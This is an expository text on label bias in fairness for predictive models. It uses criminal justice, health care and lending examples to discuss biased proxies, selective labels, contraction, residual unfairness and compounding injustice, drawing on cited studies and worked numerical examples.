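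Researchers can look for label bias without correct labels, but the methods suit some kinds of data better than others. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, study images in which annotators have outlined an object, such as a skin lesion. They search for places where the outline disagrees with a model's confident prediction, and check whether these are more common in one group. They call the results proxy estimates because the model may be wrong instead of the outline. The image does show the lesion, so a model trained on careful outlines can learn where its edge should be, whereas a court record contains no trace of an offence that nobody reported.

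### Drug and traffic offences

To separate conduct from policing, researchers need a measure of conduct that does not come from the police. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a 2006 study of Seattle by Beckett, Nyrop and Pfingst, who used surveys and direct observation to estimate the racial make-up of people delivering drugs. Among people who delivered drugs, police arrested black people at a higher rate than white people because they concentrated their resources in particular parts of the city. Cai and colleagues (2022) measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that the number of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after they adjusted for how much people sped.

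Drug sales and speeding seldom have a victim who calls the police, so the records depend heavily on where officers look. If a department then plans its patrols from those records, it can keep sending officers to the same places and recording more offences there. Surveys of drug dealing also have errors, since people may lie or refuse to answer, but those errors do not depend on where police patrol. Comparing the surveys with police records is therefore informative. According to Fogliato and colleagues, there is ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for offences of this kind.

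### Arrests for violent crime

Many researchers accept this about drug arrests but regard arrests for serious violence as a much less biased label, and several recent evaluations of risk tools have used violent arrests for that reason. This view has good support. In the United States, the racial make-up of people arrested for violence roughly matches that of the offenders victims describe in a national survey. Earlier studies of violent crimes known to police found that police arrested black offenders less often than white ones. Officers also have less discretion over whether to arrest someone when the offence is violent.

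Fogliato and colleagues examined this case using incident reports that police in 16 states sent to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They kept violent crimes with one offender and one victim, each recorded as black or white, which left about 3.5 million incidents. More than three-quarters were simple assaults. The table gives the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
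|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For these offences, the records understate violence by black offenders more than violence by white offenders, so a tool trained on them would tend to underestimate black defendants' risk relative to white defendants'. If heavier policing of black Americans led to more arrests for every kind of crime, the right-hand column would have the higher figures.

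Much of the gap comes from where the offences take place. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26 percent of simple assaults, and 89 percent of the offenders were black. In the Nashville area, they made an arrest in 54 percent, and 57 percent of the offenders were black. Within each area, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51 percent of the simple assaults by black offenders in Tennessee and only 5 percent of those by white offenders, so the statewide arrest rate was 20 points higher for white offenders. Detroit had a similar effect on the figures for Michigan.

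If two people each have a 30 percent chance of committing an assault that police hear about, then at these rates the one in Nashville has a 16 percent chance of arrest and the one in Memphis has an 8 percent chance. A tool trained on both cities' records will underestimate the risk of people like those in Memphis. If its features do not distinguish the cities, it will also be miscalibrated for arrests within each city.

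Most of these crimes had a victim of the same race as the offender, so when police solve fewer crimes by black offenders, they also solve fewer crimes against black victims. Low arrest rates therefore do not necessarily benefit black communities. One explanation for the lower rates is that police put less effort into such cases, which criminologists call benign neglect. Another is that people who have experienced misconduct or constant street stops trust the police less and are less willing to help them. Fogliato and colleagues consider both plausible, but with their data they cannot separate either from differences in how departments record crime.

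They also did not find a single "effect of race" once they adjusted for the circumstances of the crime. In a regression with the usual controls, the odds of arrest were about 27 percent higher for white robbers than for black robbers, but only 3 or 4 percent higher for white people who committed assaults than for black people who did. These estimates changed with the mix of cases. White offenders were typically more likely than black offenders to be arrested when the victim was white, but the association was weaker or reversed when the victim was black. They also cite an analysis by Lantz and Wenger of crimes that black and white people had committed together, in which police were slightly more likely to arrest the black offender.

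### How good a label is violent arrest?

These findings support part of the case for using violent arrests as a label, because they show no sign of the large excess of arrests of black offenders that the research on drugs would lead one to expect. But a label can be roughly balanced by race on average and still be badly biased between places or kinds of offence. Across the states, police made an arrest in about 63 percent of aggravated assaults and 29 percent of rapes. If one person has a 20 percent chance of committing an aggravated assault that is reported, and another has the same chance of committing a rape that is reported, the first has a 13 percent chance of arrest and the second a 6 percent chance. A tool that predicts any violent arrest would then recommend more leniency for the second person.

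The FBI data also cover only crimes that police learn about. In 2019, victims reported about two in five violent victimisations to the police. At that rate, if police make an arrest in half of the reported cases, they make one in only a fifth of all cases. The arrest rates are uncertain, because some departments may leave out incidents that did not end in an arrest. The data include some wrongful arrests and record most Hispanic people as white.

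Choosing a better label does not correct the features, either. A tool that predicts arrest for violent crime usually still relies on a person's criminal record, which may include drug arrests that depended on where the person lived. Even a complete list of arrests for violent crime would reflect some people's offending more accurately than others'. Fogliato and colleagues cite research on a small group of offenders who commit more than 100 crimes a year and have a low chance of arrest for each one.

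### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that giving a model every available column, which they call the "kitchen sink" approach, can fail when the label is biased. Developers often take this approach because they expect an informative column to improve the predictions and the algorithm to ignore a useless one.

Suppose two people have four past arrests each, one from the heavily patrolled district and one from the lightly patrolled one. If police arrest people for 80 percent of offences in the first district and 40 percent in the second, the first person has probably committed about five offences and the second about ten. The second is therefore more likely to reoffend, say with a chance of 50 percent against 30 percent for the first. The chance of arrest is then 24 percent for the first person and 20 percent for the second. A model given the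 district will correctly assign the first person the higher chance of arrest, but a judge who reads its scores as forecasts of crime will rank the two people in the wrong order. A model given only their past arrests will assign them the same score, which is less accurate about arrests but closer to the truth about conduct.

For the general result, let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the features already in the model and Z the feature the developer might add. The developer trains on Y′ but wants to predict Y. Suppose that, among people with the same X, Z is correlated positively with Y′ and negatively with Y, or the reverse. If the model is linear in Z, adding Z then increases the mean squared error on Y.

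The proof compares the two models' errors. Write F for the prediction that uses both X and Z. The error of F on Y, minus the error of the prediction that uses X alone, is

E[Var(F | X)] − 2 E[Cov(F, Y | X)]

The first term is the extra variation that Z introduces into the predictions, and it is never negative. This variation reduces the error only if it tracks the true outcome closely enough for the second term to outweigh the first. If it moves in the opposite direction to the true outcome, the covariance is negative and both terms add to the error.

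Opposite signs are enough for Z to increase the error, but Z can also increase it when the signs match. In a linear model, the formula implies that Z increases the error whenever its covariance with the true outcome, given X, is less than half its covariance with the proxy. If the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to the features, the two covariances are equal and adding features helps, as developers usually assume.

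Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial population in which past arrests depend on past behaviour, future arrests depend on future behaviour, and both depend on how heavily police patrol the neighbourhood. All variables have mean 0 and variance 1. The links from neighbourhood to arrest, from behaviour to arrest, and between past and future behaviour all have strength 0.4. When neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, the formulas in their supplement give the following root mean squared errors.

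| Model trained to predict arrests | Error on arrests | Error on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests only | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.91 | 1.07 |

Predicting the average for everyone would give an error of 1. The fuller model therefore predicts arrests better than the other model, but it predicts behaviour worse than simply using the average. By the same formulas, neighbourhood improves predictions of behaviour only when its correlation with behaviour exceeds about 0.38.

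They then turned to 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted re-arrest from age and number of past arrests. The other also used whether the arrest had taken place in a police district with disproportionately many arrests. Nobody knows which of these people reoffended, so the researchers simulated it, using this chance of reoffending:

logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρ × high-policing district)

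The function logit⁻¹ converts the total into a probability. A 30-year-old with two past arrests who lives outside a high-policing district has a 43 percent chance of reoffending. ρ sets how the district relates to crime among people of the same age and record. If ρ is −1, the same person in a high-policing district has a 21 percent chance. The simpler model had the higher AUC for reoffending when ρ was negative, and the fuller model did only when ρ was sufficiently positive.

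The simulation does not establish the true value of ρ, so it cannot settle whether courts should ignore location. Many common American tools already leave location out, while the Dutch tool OxRec includes the neighbourhood. A developer needs a view about how crimes lead to arrests to defend either choice. The model that includes location would have a higher AUC for arrests whichever choice is right, so a higher AUC does not justify including it.

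### Health costs as a measure of need

American courts have no direct record of offending, but hospitals do record illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) therefore compares a tool's scores with patients' recorded illness, which is much closer to the outcome the tool's users cared about. The commercial tool selects patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million Americans a year.

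The researchers studied 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They had the tool's inputs and scores, and the patients' later costs, diagnoses and test results. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The tool did not use race, but at the 97th percentile of its risk scores, black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

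The cause was the label the developers had trained the tool to predict, which was a patient's total medical costs in the following year. The tool predicted these costs well for both groups. At the median score, black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic conditions, black patients cost $1,801 a year less. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to treatment, such as transport, work and child care, and to discrimination and distrust of doctors. The label therefore did not distinguish low spending on a sick patient from low spending on a healthy one.

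Unlike an arrest record, a hospital bill may be perfectly accurate, but it is a mistake to read it as a measure of illness. Predicting costs made some sense, since one aim of the programme was to save money and sicker patients do cost more on average. The label had also seemed to work by the usual measures of accuracy.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same features, each with a different label. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3 percent of patients with the highest scores under each model.

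| Label used in training | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from costs to health conditions, with no fairness constraint, nearly doubled the share of black patients in the selected group. The new group accounted for less of the hospital's spending than the old one, but more of its patients' illness.

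The study's best-known figure is that removing the bias would raise the share of black patients selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers calculated this differently, by replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This used each patient's actual conditions, which a hospital does not know in advance, so the 26.7 percent is a better guide to what retraining the model would achieve.

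Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who entered the programme. They would have made up 18.3 percent if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores, and 26.9 percent if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health at each score.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

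The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect label too. A doctor has to diagnose a condition before it enters the file, so people who see doctors less often may have illnesses that nobody has recorded. If that is more common among black patients, the study understates the gap. The hospital also assumes that the sickest patients will benefit most from the programme, which even an accurate measure of illness would not establish.

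Zanger-Tishler and colleagues later used a synthetic version of the hospital data to test what a developer could do with only the cost label. They trained two models to predict future costs, one on all 150 available features and one on the 128 left after removing past costs and demographic details. At every programme size they tried, the model with fewer features selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more black patients. Past costs helped predict future costs partly because they reflected the same unequal access to care.

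Access to care can also distort a model that predicts illness. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These identify people who use a lot of health care but are not relevant to strokes. One item on the checklist is whether the developers' target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

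Even a direct measure of benefit can be contentious. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) discusses models that choose people for lung cancer screening. Some predict who will develop cancer, and others predict how many years of life screening would add. Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy on average, so researchers worry that the second kind of model will give them lower priority for reasons that have little to do with screening. The objection is to the conditions that shorten Black Americans' lives, since the predictions themselves may be correct.

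Courts cannot copy the hospital's solution, because they have no record of offences that went undetected. The nearest substitute is to ask people about their own offending, as the Pathways to Desistance study did with young people in Philadelphia and in Maricopa County, Arizona. Fogliato and colleagues caution against applying such results to older offenders or other places. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend measuring the true outcome for at least a small sample where possible. A sample too small to train a model may still be large enough to show which features make the predictions worse.

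## Outcomes observed only for some people

Records can be correct for everyone they cover and still mislead a court, because they omit outcomes that the court's decisions prevented. If a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have reoffended or missed court if released. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels because officials record them only for people who received a certain decision, in this case release on bail. Banks have the same problem because they observe repayment only on loans they made. So do hospitals, which get a test result only if a doctor orders the test. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, give the further example of child welfare agencies, whose tools are trained on the reports that caseworkers chose to pursue.

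### How past decisions distort the rates

Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases the 400 safest, of whom 40, or 10 percent, reoffend. If the judge had also released the other 600, then 240 of them, or 40 percent, would have reoffended. The true rate for all defendants is therefore 28 percent, but the rate in the court's files is 10 percent. A risk assessment tool trained on those files learns only from released defendants but scores everyone who comes before the court, so the court's own decisions cause a distribution shift. Testing the tool on held-out files will not reveal the error, because those files also describe only released defendants.

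If judges apply different standards to different groups, the records can show a false difference in reoffending between the groups or hide a real one. In the table, 10 percent of the safer defendants and 40 percent of the riskier ones would reoffend, regardless of group.

| Group | Safer defendants | Others | Whom judges release | Rate in the files | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400 | 600 | The 400 safer | 10% | 28% |
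| Second | 400 | 600 | The 400 safer and 300 others | 23% | 28% |
| Third | 700 | 300 | The 700 safer | 10% | 19% |

The first two groups are identical, but the second looks more than twice as dangerous because judges are more lenient towards it. The first and third groups actually differ by 9 points, but the judges' strict standard for both hides the difference.

Strict treatment makes the first group look safer than the second, but heavy policing made the first district look more dangerous than it was. A developer who knows only that officials treated a group harshly therefore can't tell whether its recorded rate is too high or too low.

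### What recorded features can and cannot repair

The court can correct the files if judges base their decisions only on features it records. Suppose the 600 riskier defendants in the first group are those with several prior arrests, and the judge releases 150 of them at random because the jail is full. Of the 150 released, 60 reoffend. Each released defendant represents four people with the same record, so the court counts each of the 60 four times, which gives 240 cases of reoffending. Adding the 40 cases among the safer defendants gives the correct total of 280.

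This is importance weighting again, with a weight of one divided by the chance of release. Ulichney and Coston multiply that weight by the covariate-shift weight, so that a hospital can estimate a model's error on new patients when its old files contain outcomes for only some patients. On intensive-care records, their estimates were closer to the true error than estimates from methods that corrected only for covariate shift or only for missing outcomes.

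The repair fails when judges act on something they saw and did not record. For example, 1,000 defendants might have the same age, charge and criminal record. Of these, 400 have a relative who comes to court and offers them a place to stay. If released, 10 percent of those 400 would reoffend, compared with 40 percent of the other 600. The judge releases only the 400. The files don't mention the relatives, so all 1,000 defendants appear to have had a 40 percent chance of release, and each released person gets a weight of 2.5. The weighted reoffending rate is still 10 percent, although the rate for all 1,000 would be 28 percent. The repair works only if release is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded features. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", and Ulichney and Coston note that it cannot be tested directly with the observed data.

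De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that standard corrections often fail even when judges use only recorded features. One obstacle is a lack of overlap, because judges may never release certain kinds of defendant. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using agreement among experts to fill such gaps. If judges consistently jail a certain kind of person, the developer can add those people to the training data as if they had reoffended. This is reasonable when the judges agree because they are right, but if they share a prejudice, the labels will reflect it. De-Arteaga and colleagues also suggest using the procedure to check whether a model trained only on the observed cases is likely to be unreliable or discriminatory.

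### Contraction

Courts often assign cases to whichever judge is on duty, and some judges release many more people than others. A lenient judge's files therefore include outcomes for the kinds of people a strict judge would have jailed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses these outcomes to compare a model with human judges, in a method called contraction.

Imagine three judges who each receive 1,000 defendants at random, so that each group contains about 280 people who would reoffend.

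| Judge | Released | Reoffended | Rate among released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Moderate | 700 | 150 | 21% |
| Lenient | 900 | 230 | 26% |

To compare a model with the moderate judge, the researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Take the 900 people whom the lenient judge released. All of them have a recorded outcome.
2. Use the model to rank these 900 from highest to lowest risk.
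3. Remove the 200 with the highest scores, as if the model had jailed them. With the 100 whom the lenient judge jailed, that makes 300 people in jail, the same number as under the moderate judge.
4. Count how many of the remaining 700 reoffended. If 110 of the 200 removed had reoffended, 120 of the 230 are left.
5. Compare the 120 with the moderate judge's 150.

The moderate judge and the model jail the same number of people, but fewer people reoffend under the model. The comparison doesn't require guessing how jailed people would have behaved if released. It also holds when judges use unrecorded information, because random assignment makes the groups alike in both recorded and unrecorded characteristics.

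Researchers can use contraction to simulate jailing more people than the most lenient judge did, but not fewer, because nobody knows what that judge's 100 jailed defendants would have done if released. The judge chose those 100, perhaps using unrecorded information, and the model might have released some of them. The procedure therefore tests the model's decisions added to the judge's, and it comes closest to testing the model alone when the two would have jailed the same people. The estimate is also imprecise if the most lenient judge has heard few cases.

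### The New York bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied these ideas to about 555,000 cases in New York City from 2008 to 2013. Judges released 74 percent of the defendants, and 15 percent of those released missed a court date. New York law directed judges to consider only the risk of missing court, so missing court was the main outcome, although the paper often calls it "crime" for short. The researchers trained a model of many small decision trees on the released defendants' age, current charge and criminal history, but not their race.

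Judges released nearly half of the 1 percent of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56 percent of those released missed court. This first result needs no assumption about what jailed defendants would have done. The second result came from comparing judges of different leniency. Stricter judges drew their additional detainees from all levels of predicted risk, rather than just jailing the next riskiest people on the model's list.

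Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a court that releases defendants in order of predicted risk, starting with the lowest. If the court jailed as many people as the judges had, missed court dates would fall by 24.7 percent. If it kept missed court dates at the judges' level, it could jail 41.9 percent fewer people.

Black and Hispanic people made up 82 percent of defendants and 89 percent of those whom the judges jailed. Under the simulated policy, their share of those jailed rose to 90 percent. When the researchers required equal release rates for all groups, the share fell to 82 percent and missed court dates still fell by 23 percent. The model did not reduce the disparity by itself, but a court could have used it to do so while keeping most of its benefit.

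Unlike contraction, the simulation releases some people whom judges jailed, so it has to assign them an outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues used the outcomes of released defendants with similar recorded features, which assumes that the judges' unrecorded information had no value. They then repeated the calculation assuming that jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggested, and still found gains, though smaller ones.

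The simulation also assumes that judges cared only about the outcome the model predicts. A judge who knew that a parent had a poor record of attending court, but released them to keep the family together, did not make a prediction error. The researchers partly addressed this concern by checking other outcomes, and found that re-arrests, including those for violence, also fell. But no available data could measure concern for a defendant's family. The simulated court also follows the ranking in every case, while real judges can ignore a tool, so the 24.7 percent estimates what better ranking could achieve, not what a court would gain by using the software.

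### Residual unfairness

A developer who equalises a tool's error rates among the people in the records may still leave those rates unequal in the whole population. Kallus and Zhou call this remaining inequality "residual unfairness" and show that it can disadvantage the same group that officials treated harshly before.

Suppose two groups of loan applicants each include 100 people who would repay, 50 with high credit scores and 50 with medium scores. The bank used to approve all 100 in the first group, but in the second it approved the 50 with high scores and only 10 with medium scores. A rule that approves only high scorers treats the groups equally, since half of the people in each group who would repay get a loan.

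In the files, however, the rule looks unfair to the first group. It approves 50 of that group's 100 recorded repayers (50 percent) and 50 of the second group's 60 (83 percent). A developer who wants equal approval rates among repayers (equal opportunity) will make the rule stricter for the second group, perhaps by approving only 60 percent of its high scorers. The rule then approves 30 of that group's 60 recorded repayers, so both rates are 50 percent. But the original disparity existed only in the files. Among all the people who would repay, the original rule approved 50 in each group, while the new one approves 50 in the first and 30 in the second.

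Kallus and Zhou prove a general version, which compares the scores of creditworthy people in the files with those of creditworthy people in the whole population. If past selection pushed the recorded scores down in one group and up in the other, every useful rule adjusted to equal opportunity on the files is unfair to the group whose scores were pushed up. This condition is often too strong, because a sensible bank selects high scorers in both groups. A weaker condition covers cases where selection raised the scores in both groups but by more in one. It guarantees unfairness only for rules whose thresholds lie within a certain range. In their simulated loan data, that range includes every rule that approves between 58 and 95 percent of the recorded repayers.

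They also studied New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped and searched pedestrians. They trained a model to predict whether a search would find a weapon, and adjusted it so that, among the people police had stopped, it targeted 11 percent of innocent people in every racial group. They then reweighted the data to match the city's residents by precinct and race.

| Group | Innocent people targeted, in the stop data | Innocent people targeted, in the city (estimate) |
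|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |

Equalising both kinds of error reduced the gaps, but estimates still ranged from 15 percent for white people to 22 percent for white Hispanic people.

The right-hand column describes residents accurately only if the people police did not stop resemble the people of the same race and precinct whom they did stop, even in features such as an officer's reasons for suspicion. That is doubtful, because officers stopped people partly because of those features. The table is therefore better evidence that an adjustment can fail outside the data than of how large the failure was in New York.

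Missing outcomes are fairly simple to correct for when an institution keeps complete files on the people it turned away. A bank with the refused applications can estimate each applicant's chance of approval, use those estimates to reweight the approved cases, and equalise the reweighted error rates across groups. This assumes that loan officers based their decisions only on the application.

### Measuring discrimination with randomly assigned judges

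In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) avoid that assumption by using differences between judges. They consider a tool discriminatory if it recommends release more often for white defendants than for black defendants who would behave the same way if released. This is a version of separation that applies to all defendants, including those whom judges jailed.

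Write t for the share of a group whom the tool recommends for release, q for the share who would stay out of trouble, and c for the covariance between the two, which measures how far the recommendation tracks behaviour. Then

share recommended, among those who would stay out of trouble = t + c/q

share recommended, among the rest = t − c/(1 − q)

The researchers know t, because they can run the tool on everyone. They don't know q or c for either of the two groups, which leaves four unknown quantities. In the invented court, q is 0.72. If t is 0.70 and c is 0.06, the tool recommends release for 78 percent of the people who would stay out of trouble and 49 percent of the others.

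Arnold and colleagues estimate q by extrapolating across judges. The moderate judge released 70 percent of defendants, of whom 21.4 percent reoffended, and the lenient judge released 90 percent, of whom 25.6 percent did. Extending a straight line through these two points to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone gives 27.6 percent, close to the true 28. A similar extrapolation, applied to people who both receive a favourable recommendation and do not reoffend, gives an estimate of c.

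In the New York data, a machine-learning model recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This gap accounted for 77 percent of the total racial difference in the model's recommendations. A simpler regression model gave similar results, and neither model used race as an input.

As with other measures of separation, a gap of this kind can arise under a single threshold, so it does not prove a double standard. The study adds a way to measure the gap in the whole population, whereas earlier work on error rates often could cover only released defendants.

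Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, then remove the gap. They trace it to features whose averages differ between groups, even among people who would behave the same way. For example, among defendants who would stay out of trouble, black defendants might average three prior arrests and white defendants two. A model that counts arrests will then score the black defendants as riskier. A simple correction would subtract one arrest from each black defendant's count before training. To find the right amount to subtract, the researchers need each group's average among everyone who would stay out of trouble, including people in jail. They again estimate this from differences between judges.

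In New York, the corrected algorithms eliminated discrimination by this definition and also predicted misconduct more accurately. Fairness constraints usually reduce accuracy somewhat, but here the original algorithm had learned from selected outcomes, and the method that removed the discrimination also corrected for that selection. However, a correction like the one in the example weighs the same criminal record differently depending on race, which some people would call discriminatory in itself.

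### When judges differ in more than leniency

The extrapolation assumes that judges differ mainly in leniency. If the lenient judge were also worse at recognising risk, so that 250 of the 900 people released reoffended instead of 230, the line would reach 31 percent at full release, and the court would overestimate everyone's risk.

*Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) gives an example from civil liability. Each judge hears 1,000 cases, 600 against negligent people and 400 against diligent ones. An accurate judge finds 570 negligent and 20 diligent people liable, or 59 percent. A judge who makes many mistakes finds 330 negligent and 180 diligent people liable, or 51 percent. The second judge is less severe overall but nine times as likely to find a diligent person liable.

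Now suppose that a wrongful finding of liability raises a diligent person's chance of later being negligent from 10 to 20 percent and, for simplicity, that findings affect nobody else. Of the 400 diligent people before each judge, 42 later become negligent under the first judge and 58 under the second. A researcher who compared the judges only by severity would conclude that liability makes people more careful, although it made some people less careful and nobody more careful.

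### Bounds and randomised comparisons

Some newer methods report a range when the data can't determine a single number. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-Makers*, treat the assignment of judges as an instrumental variable, meaning one that affects the decision but is unrelated to the unrecorded features of the case. They show when this is enough to determine a model's error exactly, and derive the narrowest possible bounds on that error when it isn't.

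The invented judges illustrate why leniency narrows such bounds. The strict judge's files show that 40 of 1,000 people reoffended after release but lack outcomes for 600 others, so the true rate could be anywhere from 4 to 64 percent. The lenient judge's files show that 230 of 1,000 reoffended and lack outcomes for only 100, so the rate must be between 23 and 33 percent. Because the court assigned cases at random, the narrower range also applies to the strict judge's defendants, apart from chance differences. Chen and colleagues also propose a way to train a classifier that accounts for the remaining uncertainty.

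A court can learn more by randomising whether judges see a tool's score. Ben-Michael and colleagues developed methods for such evaluations. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) credits these methods with improving on the heuristics in current use. Suppose judges without the score release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 150 of those released reoffend while 550 do not. Judges with the score release 710 of another 1,000, and 140 of those released reoffend while 570 do not. Because of the randomisation, both groups of 1,000 contain about the same number of people who would not reoffend if released. Judges with the score released 20 more of these people, so they must have jailed about 20 fewer. The court can therefore conclude that the score reduced both wrongful releases and needless detentions, without knowing what any jailed person would have done.

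The count gives only the change in each kind of error for judges who use the tool. It does not give the error rate of a tool that decides alone, because such a tool might release people whom the judges jailed in both halves of the experiment. The court can calculate bounds for those people, or release some of them and record what happens.

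## Accurate records of an unjust world

Suppose a lender or a court has corrected every fault described so far, so that its labels are accurate, no outcomes are missing, and new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. One group may still have a higher rate of bad outcomes because of past wrongs, such as segregation or exclusion from work. Better record-keeping does not remove this effect of historical injustice, because the records are already accurate.

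### A lender with sound records

An invented town has two districts, the Hill and the Flats. Scores on the local trade test are spread evenly from 1 to 100 in both. For decades, employers have hired people from the Hill who score above 20, but people from the Flats only if they score above 60. A lender once made small loans to 1,000 people from each district, whatever their circumstances, and recorded who defaulted. In both districts, 5 percent of borrowers with steady work defaulted, compared with 25 percent of those without it.

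| | Hill | Flats |
|---|---|---|
| People with steady work | 800 | 400 |
| Defaults among them | 40 | 20 |
| People without steady work | 200 | 600 |
| Defaults among them | 50 | 150 |
| Default rate for the district | 9% | 17% |

The lender now approves anyone whose chance of default is 10 percent or less, which means anyone with steady work. It approves 80 percent of applicants from the Hill and 40 percent from the Flats. Its model does not use the applicant's district, its predictions are calibrated in both districts, and the lender applies the same threshold to everyone.

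A lender that knew who would repay would still approve 91 percent of people from the Hill and 83 percent from the Flats, but that gap is much smaller than the actual one. Eidelson (2021) explains in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* why prediction tends to widen such gaps. Members of a disadvantaged group who will do well look less promising beforehand because they have more in common with people who will do badly. In the Flats, 450 people without steady work would repay, but the lender cannot tell them apart from the 150 who would not.

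### Two assumptions about groups

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, in *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2016), name two assumptions that people bring to a gap like this. One is "what you see is what you get", that the data show people roughly as they are. The other is "we're all equal", that the groups are actually alike and any difference in the data is a distortion. Someone who accepts the first assumption will find the lender's approval rates unremarkable, while someone who accepts the second will take them as evidence of bias and may want the lender to approve the same share of applicants from each district.

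The defaults in the lender's files happened, so the districts do have different default rates. They may still be alike in skill, or in how often people would have defaulted if employers had treated everyone the same. But nobody has observed a town with equal treatment, and the lender's 2,000 rows cannot confirm either claim. The same rows could have come from a town where a flood destroyed the workplaces in the Flats and nobody was to blame.

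Jones and Glocker (2025) describe a "no fair lunch" problem in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*. For any dataset, one can construct opposing causal models that fit it equally well, and a fairness method that suits one may not suit another. Every fairness method therefore relies on causal assumptions from outside the data, as well as an ethical judgement about which causes are unfair.

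Outside evidence can help. The trade test suggests that employers apply a double standard. But if the schools in the Flats had been worse, the test scores would also reflect past injustice, and the assumption of equality would have to apply to children before they started school.

A developer can adopt one of these assumptions simply by choosing a method. The training method by Adriaensen and colleagues, which corrects data for a bias that the user describes, assumes that the true features and outcomes are unrelated to group unless the user specifies otherwise. That assumption is reasonable when officials have mislabelled people. But if the lender used the method to correct its labels, part of the default rate in the Flats would be treated as a recording error, even though the lender really lost the money. The method has a separate template for historical bias, but the user has to know to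 choose it.

### Hellman's argument from compounding injustice

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, the legal scholar Hellman (2020) argues that there can be a moral reason not to act on an accurate prediction. In her main example, a life insurer charges Amy more because her partner has abused her. Abused women are more likely to die during the policy's term, so the price is actuarially correct. But the higher price adds a financial loss to the injury Amy has already suffered from the abuse.

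The argument has three premises:

1. A person has some trait because of an earlier wrong against her.
2. A decision maker who takes that wrong or its direct effects as a reason to disadvantage her carries the wrong forward.
3. Decision makers have a moral reason to avoid carrying wrongs forward.

So there is a reason against the decision, though other reasons may outweigh it. Hellman calls the third premise the anti-compounding injustice principle. "Compound" has two meanings here. The harm is a mixture of what the abuser did and what the insurer does, and the insurer compounds the abuse by making its effects worse.

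The idea is older than machine learning. Hellman (2017), in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, finds it in a 1969 case in which a US appeals court prohibited a seniority system that kept African Americans out of a company's better-paid jobs. It also fits the Supreme Court's decision in *Reed v. Reed* to strike down an Idaho law that preferred men to women as administrators of estates. Eidelson notes that men in Idaho in 1970 may well have had more business experience than women on average, but on Hellman's account the law was still objectionable because society had denied women the chance to gain it.

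### Whether a wrong caused the trait

The lender cannot be sure that discrimination explains why a particular applicant is out of work. Of the 600 people in the Flats without steady work, 400 scored between 21 and 60, and employers would have hired them if they had come from the Hill. The other 200 would have been out of work anyway. If the lender does not know the scores, refusing one of the 600 has a two-in-three chance of compounding an injustice. Hellman accepts such uncertainty. People have to act on the best evidence they have, and the reason against an action is weaker when the action is less likely to compound an injustice.

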